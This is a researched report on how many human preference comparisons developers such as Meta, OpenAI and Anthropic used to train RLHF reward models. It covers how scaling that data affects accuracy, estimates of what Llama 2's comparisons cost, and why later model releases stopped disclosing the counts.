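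The researchers suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group barely changed after that, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. From the later millions of pairs, the model mostly learned exceptions to the crude rule that longer answers are better. If the people who judged the answers in a test set tend to favor long ones, learning those exceptions does little to raise the model's score.

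Wang and colleagues also trained 72-billion-parameter reward models, without the Stack Exchange stage, on three ordinary preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The models matched users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena 64.8%, 65.1% and 68.1% of the time. Agreement rose by an average of half a percentage point per doubling of the data, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelers.

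### Careful labels can replace a lot of volume

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered millions of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million of them without checking the labels did not improve their reward model. When people and AI models filtered the pairs first, accuracy rose steadily as the dataset grew, with the largest gain in the stage that added the most pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

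The researchers then took pairs that the filter had discarded, swapped their "chosen" and "rejected" labels, and added them back. This improved the reward model again, which means many of the discarded pairs must have been labeled the wrong way round. AI models had supplied many of the labels in these public datasets, so the result doesn't show that 12 million human judgments would be equally useless.

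A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what Meta and OpenAI did. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time. The scores are averages across several reward model tests.

| What annotators worked with | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
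| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking answers | 74.2 | 3.2 |

At OpenAI's 2020 rate, a gain of 3.2 points would take nearly eight times as much data. This estimate is rough because the tests are different, but it makes WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison seem less excessive.

More data can make up for annotators' random mistakes, which tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but it reinforces any misconception the annotators share. The annotators in OpenAI's 2019 project rewarded copied sentences, and ten times as many judgments from them would presumably have produced a model that copied just as much.

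Even random labeling mistakes make reward models less accurate. When Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in each dataset, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They call this robust, but a model whose best accuracy was 65% would fall to about 51%, close to guessing, if it kept only 79% of that. The predicted preferences also moved toward 50%, so the reward model separated good responses from bad ones less clearly, which could weaken the training signal for the policy.

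### New comparisons usually bring new prompts

In most of these experiments, adding comparisons also meant adding prompts. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Their formula therefore can't separate the effect of extra judgments from the effect of a wider range of prompts. Anthropic's and Meta's trends have the same problem, since annotators kept writing new prompts throughout. For a fixed set of prompts, the benefit of more comparisons is probably smaller than any of these rates.

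Choosing the right prompts can also save data. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) kept only the 10% of prompts where preferences between a model's possible responses varied most. A chat model trained directly on those comparisons won 37.0% of the time in a standard test, while one trained on the full dataset reached 36.5% at its best. The other 90% of prompts seem to have added little, though the difference is too small to show that less data is better. The paper describes the labels in this experiment as human, but they came from UltraFeedback, which an AI model labeled.

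The largest claimed reduction in comparisons comes from choosing them during training. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare next. This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. They project that a million comparisons would match a billion, but that is far outside the range they tested, and a reward model, rather than people, picked the better response in each comparison. Their standard method also took every response from the starting model. Anthropic and Meta were already switching to newer models as they collected data, so they would have gained less.

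If label quality stays the same, more comparisons slowly raise accuracy and let the developer train the policy further before it starts exploiting the reward model. They don't correct mistakes that the annotators share. Meta's chart suggests that more comparisons were still helping at 1.4 million, but Meta didn't test whether a smaller set with more careful labels would have worked as well.

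## What else made developers collect more?

Money and management support best explain the jump from about 162,000 comparisons at Anthropic in 2022 to 1.4 million at Meta in 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a chat model became a priority for Meta, and the Llama 2 team had an annotation budget in the millions of dollars. The team soon decided to spend the money on comparisons rather than written examples. Old comparisons also become less useful as a model changes, but that is a better explanation for why Meta kept collecting them than for why the batches grew so large.

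### Old comparisons go stale

Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because they expected the reward model to lose accuracy as the chat model's responses changed. They checked their reward model against a more general one trained on public datasets and saw no sign that it was drifting away from human preferences, which they suspected was partly due to the regular updates. They didn't publish a test of whether new comparisons worked better than the same number of old ones.

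Collecting more comparisons of an old policy's responses may not solve the problem, because even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model can still score a new policy's responses inaccurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. A reward model can only approximate what people want, and training makes the approximation best for the responses in its data. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve will be wrong on the right half, no matter how many points on the left were measured.

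This is a reason to collect fresher comparisons, though, which can reduce the number a developer needs. Asghari and colleagues tested a method that switches to responses from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 comparisons. They write that periodic updates are known to work better than collecting all comparisons on the starting model's responses, and that more frequent updates help more.

Other tests give mixed results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on comparisons. A lightly trained Mistral model learned more from a much larger model's responses than from its own, but for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that already followed instructions well, the larger model's responses worked worse than their own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training Phi-2, a small model, on its own responses made it worse.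 These results don't directly test Meta's warning about reward model accuracy, because DPO has no separate reward model.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on RLHF at the AI company Hugging Face, said on the podcast Latent Space in January 2024 that a first batch of comparisons may be of little use by the time the fifth arrives, but added, "We don't really know." In his newsletter, Interconnects, he wrote in 2024 that Hugging Face had tried and failed to reuse one model's comparisons for another under a small paid contract. Meta, however, kept all its helpfulness comparisons in the training data for its final helpfulness reward model, so it evidently saw some value in the early ones.

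Developers can now update a reward model without new human judgments. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves one using only those responses. Meta still collects new judgments for some products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chat models, with annotators judging responses in each development cycle.

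The need for fresh data also doesn't explain the size of Llama 2's batches. If Meta had collected 14 batches the size of its first, it would have had about 78,000 comparisons, little more than OpenAI had in 2020. The total reached 1.4 million because the batches grew, and the last was 45 times larger than the first.

### The tasks got broader

OpenAI's 2020 comparisons covered one task, summarizing Reddit posts. A general assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and a reward model trained only on comparisons of summaries has little basis for judging a poem or medical advice. Developers therefore need some comparisons for each new kind of task.

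Safety adds many more situations. Touvron and colleagues call it a "long-tail" problem, meaning the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. Even a large random sample of ordinary conversations would contain few of these cases, so Meta paid annotators to look for them.

Adding safety data may also increase the amount of helpfulness data a developer needs. Meta trained six versions of its model with the same helpfulness data but different amounts of safety data, from none to all of it. Safety scores rose with more safety data, while average helpfulness scores stayed the same. The researchers suspected that helpfulness didn't fall because they already had enough helpfulness data. They didn't repeat the experiment with less helpfulness data, so it is unclear how much was enough.

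But projects that covered a broader range of tasks didn't consistently collect more comparisons. InstructGPT handled almost any written instruction, with only about 33,000 ranking tasks in its training set. Llama 2's range was in some ways narrower, since project leader Thomas Scialom told Latent Space in July 2024 that the team collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. If breadth had been the main cause, Llama 2's total should have been much closer to InstructGPT's.

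### The pairs became harder to judge

Touvron and colleagues say near-ties became more common in Llama 2's later batches because the chat model had improved, so annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. The prompts also seem to have become harder for the model. When the researchers scored responses to prompts from each batch, later batches scored lower.

Close pairs are also hard for reward models. The table shows how often each of Meta's final reward models chose the same response as the annotator on test data from its specialty.

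| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model was more accurate on clear pairs in the safety data, at 89.9%, than on clear pairs in the helpfulness data. Both models' overall accuracy is below the simple average of their accuracy on the four grades, which is 66% for helpfulness and 73% for safety, presumably because the test data contained more close pairs than clear ones.

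In principle, close pairs need many more judgments. If 80% of people prefer response A, a single annotator will choose A 80% of the time. If only 55% prefer A, it takes a majority vote of about 70 annotators to choose A that reliably. A reward model can pool evidence from similar comparisons, so it doesn't need 70 votes on each pair, but it still learns much less from each close comparison.

It isn't clear that Meta collected more comparisons for this reason. Touvron and colleagues attribute the change in grades to improvements in the model, and they write that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the chat model. That would be a reason to look for clearer pairs, for example by finding prompts the model still handles badly, rather than to collect more close ones.

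### From written examples to comparisons

Many of Meta's researchers wanted to rely on written examples at first. Touvron and colleagues recall that reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed "somewhat shadowy" to language researchers. A written answer also contains more information than a choice between two answers.

Scialom originally planned to collect another 100,000 written examples and "a bit of preference", because other developers were doing it. But within a few weeks, the model's answers were usually better than the annotators'. Scialom first suspected that the annotators were bad but, after checking, concluded that the model was good.

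Meta stopped collecting written examples at 27,540. It had already set aside millions of examples from outside datasets because a smaller number of carefully written ones gave better results. For safety training, the team switched entirely to RLHF after a few thousand written examples, because the model's safe responses were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

Meta had about 51 comparisons for every written example. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had only 2.6 ranking tasks for every prompt in its SFT data, although each ranking contained at least six pairs.

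The change could have freed up a lot of annotators' time. Meta didn't publish how long either task took, but if writing a good answer takes as long as making five comparisons, for example, dropping 100,000 written examples would leave time for 500,000 comparisons. Scialom also said that comparisons cost less and are easier to collect than written answers. When Meta trained Llama 3, it used almost no human-written answers and started from responses that Llama 2 had generated.

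This is one of the best-documented causes, since it appears in both the paper and Scialom's interview. It explains how Meta divided its budget, but not why the budget was so large.

### Money and suppliers

ChatGPT came out about two weeks after Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Scialom said Meta's leaders then wanted a competitor as soon as possible and made Llama 2 one of the company's main priorities. Meta's first annotation project for RLHF had been a follow-up to Galactica, so the team had to develop its contracts, instructions and training methods quickly.

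The Llama 2 team also had to decide how much data to buy without knowing how much it needed. Scialom said the team had "no idea" whether the right number of annotations was 100,000, 1 million or 10 million, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published the details of their chat products. Asked again in 2024, he said he still didn't know, only that the benefit of more data hadn't leveled off. The team had a large budget and accuracy was still rising, so it had little reason to stop early.

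A company also needs a supplier of annotators. Lambert writes that data vendors can't meet demand and favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, which would have helped Meta. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. A Latent Space host said in the January 2024 episode that Scale AI openly claims to have supplied all the data for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues refer to vendors and platforms in the plural, so Meta may have used others too.

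OpenAI was already using a vendor, Scale, for its summarization data in 2019. Vendors may have been able to provide far more labelers by 2023, but it is unclear how much their capacity had grown.

### What Llama 2's comparisons may have cost

Meta hasn't confirmed any estimate of what it paid. The best-known estimates all come from Lambert, who multiplied the amount of data by what he took to be market prices.

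In his July 2023 review, Lambert estimated the cost at about $25 million in the summary and $20 million further down. He soon corrected the second figure to "$8million+" but left the first in place, so both still circulate. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he explained that he had confused prompts with turns. A conversation averages about four turns, and each turn can produce a comparison. In the January 2024 interview, he estimated $6 million to $8 million, "if not more", because Meta had probably also bought data that it threw away.

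LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, from July 2023, also gives a figure of about $8 million, but it cites a blog post analyzing Llama 2, so this isn't a separate estimate. Lambert's later figure of $10 million to $20 million or more comes from the 2024 Interconnects post about Llama 3.1 and seems to refer to that model.

*The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, gives a much lower estimate, assuming a price of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison.

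| Estimate | Total for 1,418,091 comparisons | Price per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, uncorrected | $20 million to $25 million | $14.10 to $17.63 |
| Lambert, corrected in July 2023 | About $8 million | $5.64 |
| Lambert, January 2024 | $6 million to $8 million | $4.23 to $5.64 |
| *The Economics of Alignment* | $0.4 million to $1 million | $0.30 to $0.67 |

The lowest estimate, $0.67 per comparison, is probably too low. If a comparison took two to five minutes, that would be $8 to $20 an hour, which would have to cover the vendor's costs and profit as well as the annotator's pay. Scialom's description of a budget "in millions of dollars" also fits Lambert's corrected figures better, although that budget covered written examples too.

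These estimates can't show that money caused the growth, because they start from the number of comparisons, and a larger count automatically produces a larger bill. Scialom's account is better evidence because he had the budget before the team decided what to spend it on.

### Which causes were new in 2023?

Anthropic's project is the most useful one to compare with Llama 2, because it also trained a general chat model to be both helpful and safe. The table shows whether each cause was already present in Anthropic's project in 2022, and whether Meta's researchers gave it as a reason for collecting preference comparisons.

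| Cause | Did Meta's researchers give it as a reason? | Was it present at Anthropic in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale comparisons | Yes, in the paper | Yes, Anthropic updated its models about weekly in the last stage |
| Broader tasks | For separate safety data, but not for the size of the total | Yes |
| Harder pairs | No, others can only infer it | Yes, reward model accuracy fell from 74% to 67% |
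| Fewer written examples | Yes, in the paper and Scialom's interview | Yes, Anthropic skipped SFT |
| A larger budget | Scialom described the budget, but the link to the total is an inference | Probably not on Meta's scale |

Anthropic collected about 4,400 comparisons a week in its last stage, with a core group of about 30 annotators. Meta collected 249,356 in its last batch, about 57 times as many. The first four causes applied to both companies, so they can't easily explain such a large difference. Meta could pay for far more annotators, and it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT without knowing how many comparisons that would take.

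The case that money explains the growth in comparisons is still partly circumstantial, since Anthropic didn't publish its budget either. It also applies only to the increase from 2022 to 2023. Between 2020 and 2022, the move from summaries to open-ended requests and conversations probably mattered more.

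## What figures have developers published since Llama 2?

Chalkidis surveyed 17 model releases that came after Llama 2, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found no total for human comparisons in any of them. Meta came closest with Llama 3, publishing the percentage of comparisons in each category but not the number. Alibaba reported about 150,000 pairs for Qwen2.5, but it built them by checking which responses were correct. NVIDIA has released human comparisons with exact counts, though its largest set is about 3% the size of Llama 2's.

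### An audit of six model families

For a survey, Chalkidis read the papers, technical reports and model cards (documents describing a model and its testing) for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covers ten questions about each model family, including how much human preference data the developer collected, who chose the goals of training, how the developer hired annotators, and whether it released the data.

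Chalkidis graded the answers from 0 to 4, where 0 means no information, 1 or 2 means limited and vague information, 3 means a nearly complete answer, and 4 means an answer that meets the standards of open science. Only early releases in the GPT, Claude and Llama families had high-quality information. Later documents contained much less information or none.

The table shows each developer's last figure for human comparisons and what its later documents contain.

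| Developer | Last published figure | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33,207 training prompts with ranked responses (InstructGPT, 2022) | Mention more comparisons for GPT-4, without a number; nothing on volume for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | About 162,000 comparisons (2022) | Mention non-English feedback for Claude 2 and paid comparisons for Claude 3, without numbers |
| Google | None | Mention human preferences for Gemini and Gemma, without numbers |
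| Meta | 1,418,091 comparisons (Llama 2, 2023) | Percentages for Llama 3; human-generated data from vendors for Llama 4, without a number |
| Alibaba | None | About 150,000 pairs for Qwen2.5, based on checks of correctness |

OpenAI had stopped giving a figure before Llama 2 came out. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, it wrote only that it had collected "additional labeled comparison data" for its reward models, so Meta's figure was already an exception when it appeared four months later. OpenAI also added synthetic comparisons to GPT-4's reward model data, to reduce how often the model made up details that weren't in a text it had been given. A single total for all the comparisons would therefore have mixed human and machine judgments.

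Anthropic's Claude 3 report describes how the company collected human feedback but doesn't give the number of comparisons. The company hired people through several data platforms to choose the better of a model's responses, rate responses against various criteria, and try to provoke unsafe behavior. The Claude 4 document, from May 2025, has a similar passage, which suggests that Anthropic was still paying for comparisons then. But Chalkidis found no explanation in the Claude 4 or GPT-5 documents of how the developers used human judgments in training.

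The survey is a working paper by one person, and parts of its summary don't match the original documents. It gives a range of 50,000 to 200,000 pairs for the early projects, apparently counting InstructGPT's 51,094 prompts as one pair each. It also suggests that OpenAI's customers may have compared responses, but they only supplied prompts. For Llama 3, the line it quotes about collecting "larger datasets" comes from a passage on supervised fine-tuning. None of these errors causes it to miss a published total, but it does omit Alibaba's 150,000 pairs.

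Chalkidis's survey, last updated in September 2025, doesn't cover DeepSeek, Mistral or Moonshot's Kimi. One of the 17 later releases, Gemini 2, had no technical documentation to examine.

### Llama 3: percentages without a total

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes a table of Meta's human preference data similar to the one for Llama 2, but with percentages instead of counts.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
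|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 1,000 | 271 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 | 1,621 | 463 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 1,299 | 421 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 708 | 130 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 1,042 | 284 |

Code, reasoning and languages other than English, which Meta's annotations for Llama 2 had left out, made up 18% of the comparisons for Llama 3. To get better coding data, Meta trained a separate version of the model on a trillion more tokens, mostly code, and had annotators work with its responses. It did something similar for the other languages.

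Meta wrote that prompts and responses had become longer since Llama 2, which it took as a sign of more complex tasks. The average example was 30% longer than Llama 2's overall average but only 3% longer than the average in Llama 2's last batch, so most of the increase happened before Meta finished collecting data for Llama 2.

Estimating a total requires assuming one of the missing numbers. If Meta collected as many general English comparisons for Llama 3 as it did comparisons of all kinds for Llama 2, the Llama 3 total would be about 1.73 million (1,418,091 / 0.8199), but the paper gives no reason to think the two numbers were equal. Meta says it stopped using preference grades to set a margin in the reward model's loss because the margin became less useful with "data scaling". This is consistent with a larger dataset than Llama 2's but doesn't show how much larger.

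Even a published total would have been hard to compare with Llama 2's, because Meta changed several of its rules:

- **Discarded comparisons.** Annotators still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta trained only on the top two, "significantly better" and "better". For Llama 2, it had trained on all four. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages describe the data before or after this filter.
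- **Edited responses.** After choosing a response, annotators could improve it, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback. Meta ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Three ranked responses contain three pairs, so one task could count as one comparison or three.
- **Different data for different stages.** Meta collected data and retrained its models in six rounds. In each round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, while the chat model trained mainly on the latest batches through direct preference optimization (DPO). The two stages therefore had different totals.

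According to the paper, Meta's annotators compared responses at every turn of a conversation, and Meta split each conversation into separate examples. Conversations averaged 3.8 turns, so a typical one would have produced about four overlapping comparisons, much like Anthropic's in 2022.

Meta published counts for other data in the same paper. It generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for supervised fine-tuning, including about a million that it checked by running the code and about 1.2 million for tasks such as explaining or documenting code. For the supervised fine-tuning data as a whole, it again gave only percentages, whereas the Llama 2 paper gave the number of written examples and the number of comparisons.

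According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, so there is no later version of the Llama 3 table.

### Qwen2.5: 150,000 pairs of a different kind

According to Chalkidis's summary, Qwen2.5 used millions of preference pairs, but the survey's own entry for Qwen lists no figure. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) does give a figure for preference pairs. It uses "millions" for the supervised fine-tuning examples instead, and later puts those at "over 1 million".

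Alibaba's researchers used about 150,000 pairs for DPO. The pairs covered mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and following precise instructions, where answers can often be checked. The researchers had their model write several responses to each new question, then tested them with methods such as running code and matching answers. They used responses that passed as the chosen ones in the pairs and responses that failed as the rejected ones. People and automated systems then reviewed the data, but the report doesn't give the number of pairs people reviewed.

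The 150,000 examples are formatted as preference pairs, but most of them probably don't record a person's choice. A program can produce such a pair by finding one correct and one incorrect answer, without anyone reading either. The figure therefore doesn't measure the same thing as Llama 2's 1,418,091, which counts human comparisons.

Alibaba used human comparisons later, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Labelers followed six criteria, including truthfulness, conciseness and lack of bias. The responses came from versions of Qwen at different stages of training, sampled at different temperatures. Both people and automated systems labeled the pairs, and Alibaba added the DPO data to them. The reward model's dataset was therefore probably larger than 150,000 pairs, but people could have labeled anywhere from a small fraction to a majority of the pairs outside the DPO data.

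The earlier *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "pre-compiled preference dataset", but Chalkidis found no size for it. In a second stage, a reward model picked the best and worst of several new responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the chat model on those pairs. This method can produce a very large number of pairs without new human judgments, so even an exact count of Qwen2's pairs would show little about how much annotation Alibaba paid for.

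### Counts from open datasets

Lambert names two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent releases of human preference data for language models. The first has about 7,000 comparisons. The second has just over 40,000 and covers several languages and kinds of task.

Both datasets are small by 2023 standards. HelpSteer2-Preference is not much larger than Llama 2's first weekly batch, and HelpSteer3-Preference is smaller than its fifth. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, is about four times as large as HelpSteer3-Preference. But the two newer datasets include only what NVIDIA chose to release, and companies with the largest chat products have released nothing comparable, so the public figures don't establish that developers have needed fewer comparisons since 2022.

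*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports using 150,000 labeled examples to train a reward model. The figure matches Qwen2.5's by coincidence, and the data was for a research method rather than a major chat product. Other open projects, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, have published counts in the millions, but AI models supplied many of the labels.

Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as a smaller purchase of preference data. Lambert's later estimates for Llama 2 imply a price of $4.23 to $5.64 per comparison. At that price, the contract would buy roughly 89,000 to 118,000 comparisons, at least twice as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference. This is only a rough guide, because prices vary with the difficulty of the task and may have changed since, but it suggests that an ordinary private purchase can be larger than the largest recent public dataset.

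Lambert also writes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human comparisons by using AI feedback or existing reward models. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. A developer that publishes no count may have collected several million human comparisons or hardly any.

### What the transparency index measures

The broadest regular check on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model adaptable to many uses.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. It covered each company's main model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4.

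Two groups of indicators are relevant to preference data. The 12 "data acquisition" indicators cover where a company gets its data and how it treats the people who produce it. The five "data properties" indicators cover the data's size and content, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
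| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI's 8% is one point out of 12, and Anthropic's 25% is three points. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for data properties, the lowest-scoring area of the index.

Three of the data acquisition indicators require a company to name its five largest sources of new human-generated data, describe the instructions it gave, and explain how much it paid the workers, where they live and what protections they have. The notes for companies in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* count human preference judgments on a model's responses as human-generated data, so these indicators apply to comparisons.

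But none of the three indicators requires companies to report how many comparisons people made. A company can list its largest sources in order without giving the size of any of them. Five companies, including Meta and Alibaba, earned the point for a separate indicator on data size, but it covers all the data used to build a model, and comparisons are a tiny part of that. Meta disclosed about 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Llama 4 Scout. All the comparisons for Llama 2 contained about 1.13 billion tokens, or 0.003% of that amount. Meta could have collected ten times as many comparisons for Llama 4 without changing the rounded total.

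A point in the index doesn't always mean that the information is public. The researchers generally gave credit when a company clearly explained that a contract prevented it from disclosing something. They also gave credit when a company named another party as the only one with the information.

IBM earned every point in these two groups and also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for post-training (the stages after pretraining) and related experiments. That $2 million is less than Lambert's lowest estimate for Llama 2's comparisons alone, $6 million. IBM listed another $4 million for data processing, so it may have spent more than $2 million on human judgments. Its cost breakdown is useful even without a count of comparisons.

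The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Changes to the test may explain part of this fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others were stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. OpenAI and Meta submitted reports, but Anthropic didn't, so the researchers gathered its public information themselves.

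Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, these two ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two by 2025. The companies that had published the largest counts of human judgments were now among the less open ones, although the overall scores depend on much more than preference data.

### What disclosure laws require

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they trained on. The summary must include the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data, but it doesn't require a separate count of human comparisons.

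The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. The European Commission's template for it covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, but it asks developers to choose from wide ranges for the overall size of each type of data, such as text or images. As with the index's indicator for data size, the total would include so much pretraining text that readers couldn't work out the number of comparisons from it.

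Meta's public page about its AI training data describes labels only in general terms. According to the page, Meta generally trains its models on trillions of tokens, mostly without labels. The labels "might" show a text's topic, sentiment, safety or relevance, describe an image, or record human ratings. Those ratings could include preference comparisons or scores for single responses, but the passage gives no number for either.

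## Why did leading developers stop giving the figures?

Competition is the best-supported reason. OpenAI cited it when withholding the details of GPT-4's training in March 2023, and the company's chief scientist said it was a bigger reason than safety. AI feedback, automatic checks and users' ratings have since made a single count of human comparisons less informative, but that doesn't explain why Meta published percentages for Llama 3 without the total. Some developers may also prefer not to draw attention to their annotators, though this is hard to test because they withhold so much else.

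### The reasons on record

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names RLHF as a training method but gives almost no other details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more with some outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

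The day after GPT-4's release, The Verge published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details, though he expected that to change. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same.

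Safety is a weak reason for withholding the number of comparisons in particular. Sutskever worried that people could do great harm with powerful models, but knowing how many comparisons were used to train one wouldn't help them do it.

Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that some observers suspected OpenAI withheld details of its training data because it feared copyright claims. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Copyright could explain silence about text copied from the web, but not about comparisons, which mostly involve responses written by the company's own models.

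The French developer Mistral has given similar reasons. The user dkgaraujo asked about the data behind one of its models in *Training data?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral declined to share details "due to the highly competitive nature of the field". Mistral also says on a help page that keeping datasets and training methods private protects its intellectual property and the quality of its models.

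xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a more detailed argument when it sued to block California's law on training data. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and how it cleans them, are trade secrets. xAI argued that rivals who knew the sizes could work out what they lacked and fill the gaps.

A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors'. In July 2026, CAIDP expected an appeals court to rule later that year, according to its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

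These statements are all about training data in general and don't mention preference comparisons, so it is an inference that they also explain the missing counts.

### Does competition fit what developers withheld?

We would expect a company worried about rivals to withhold other useful training details too, and OpenAI did. It disclosed more about the human judgments it used to evaluate GPT-4. Annotators compared GPT-4's responses with GPT-3.5's on 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. Publishing that result promoted GPT-4 without helping competitors build a similar model, whereas the number of comparisons used in training would have been useful to competitors but not as advertising.

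A reliable figure from OpenAI could have kept Meta from buying far too many or too few comparisons for Llama 2. Scialom's team had to plan the model without knowing how much data it needed, even to within a factor of ten. At the prices implied by Lambert's later estimates, 10 million comparisons would cost roughly $38 million to $51 million more than 1 million.

If competition explains the secrecy, companies that don't depend on selling access to their models should also be more open. The evidence is mixed. NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips, has released preference datasets with exact counts, and Meta published its total for Llama 2, which it gave away. But Meta also gave away Llama 3 without publishing a total, and Mistral refused to describe the data for a model that anyone could download. IBM sells AI products, yet it earned full marks for data disclosure in the transparency index.

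Meta may have had less to protect in 2023, when it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. By 2024 it had experience that newer competitors lacked, and Interconnects described human datasets from this period as "costly and guarded". Meta could therefore have become more secretive for the same reason as OpenAI, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not explain why it omits the total.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for why old figures stay secret. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so the number of comparisons used to train it would be of little use to a rival today. Old figures may stay unpublished simply because the researchers have moved on to another model and nobody has much reason to publish the count.

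### Has a human count stopped meaning much?

Chalkidis thinks secrecy is part of the reason but gives more weight to other factors, including the growing use of AI feedback, in which a model makes the preference judgments, and of tasks whose results a program can check. If human comparisons had become a minor part of training, developers could have stopped counting them without any commercial motive.

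Llama 3's preference data still came from human annotators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does say that "most of our training data is model-generated," but the statement seems to refer to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. It comes right after a description of those examples, in a passage about cleaning post-training data. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning examples, for instance.

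Automation multiplied the effect of those human judgments. Meta used rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts, typically generating 10 to 30 new responses to each. Picking the best of 30 implies 29 preferences without another human judgment, so a total that mixed these with the annotators' choices would mean very little.

Meta often didn't need preferences for code. Llama 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem along with tests, ran the tests, and used the error messages to revise solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. Meta's researchers wrote that human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding problems, but that synthetic data was cheaper, easier to produce in bulk, and not limited by what annotators knew.

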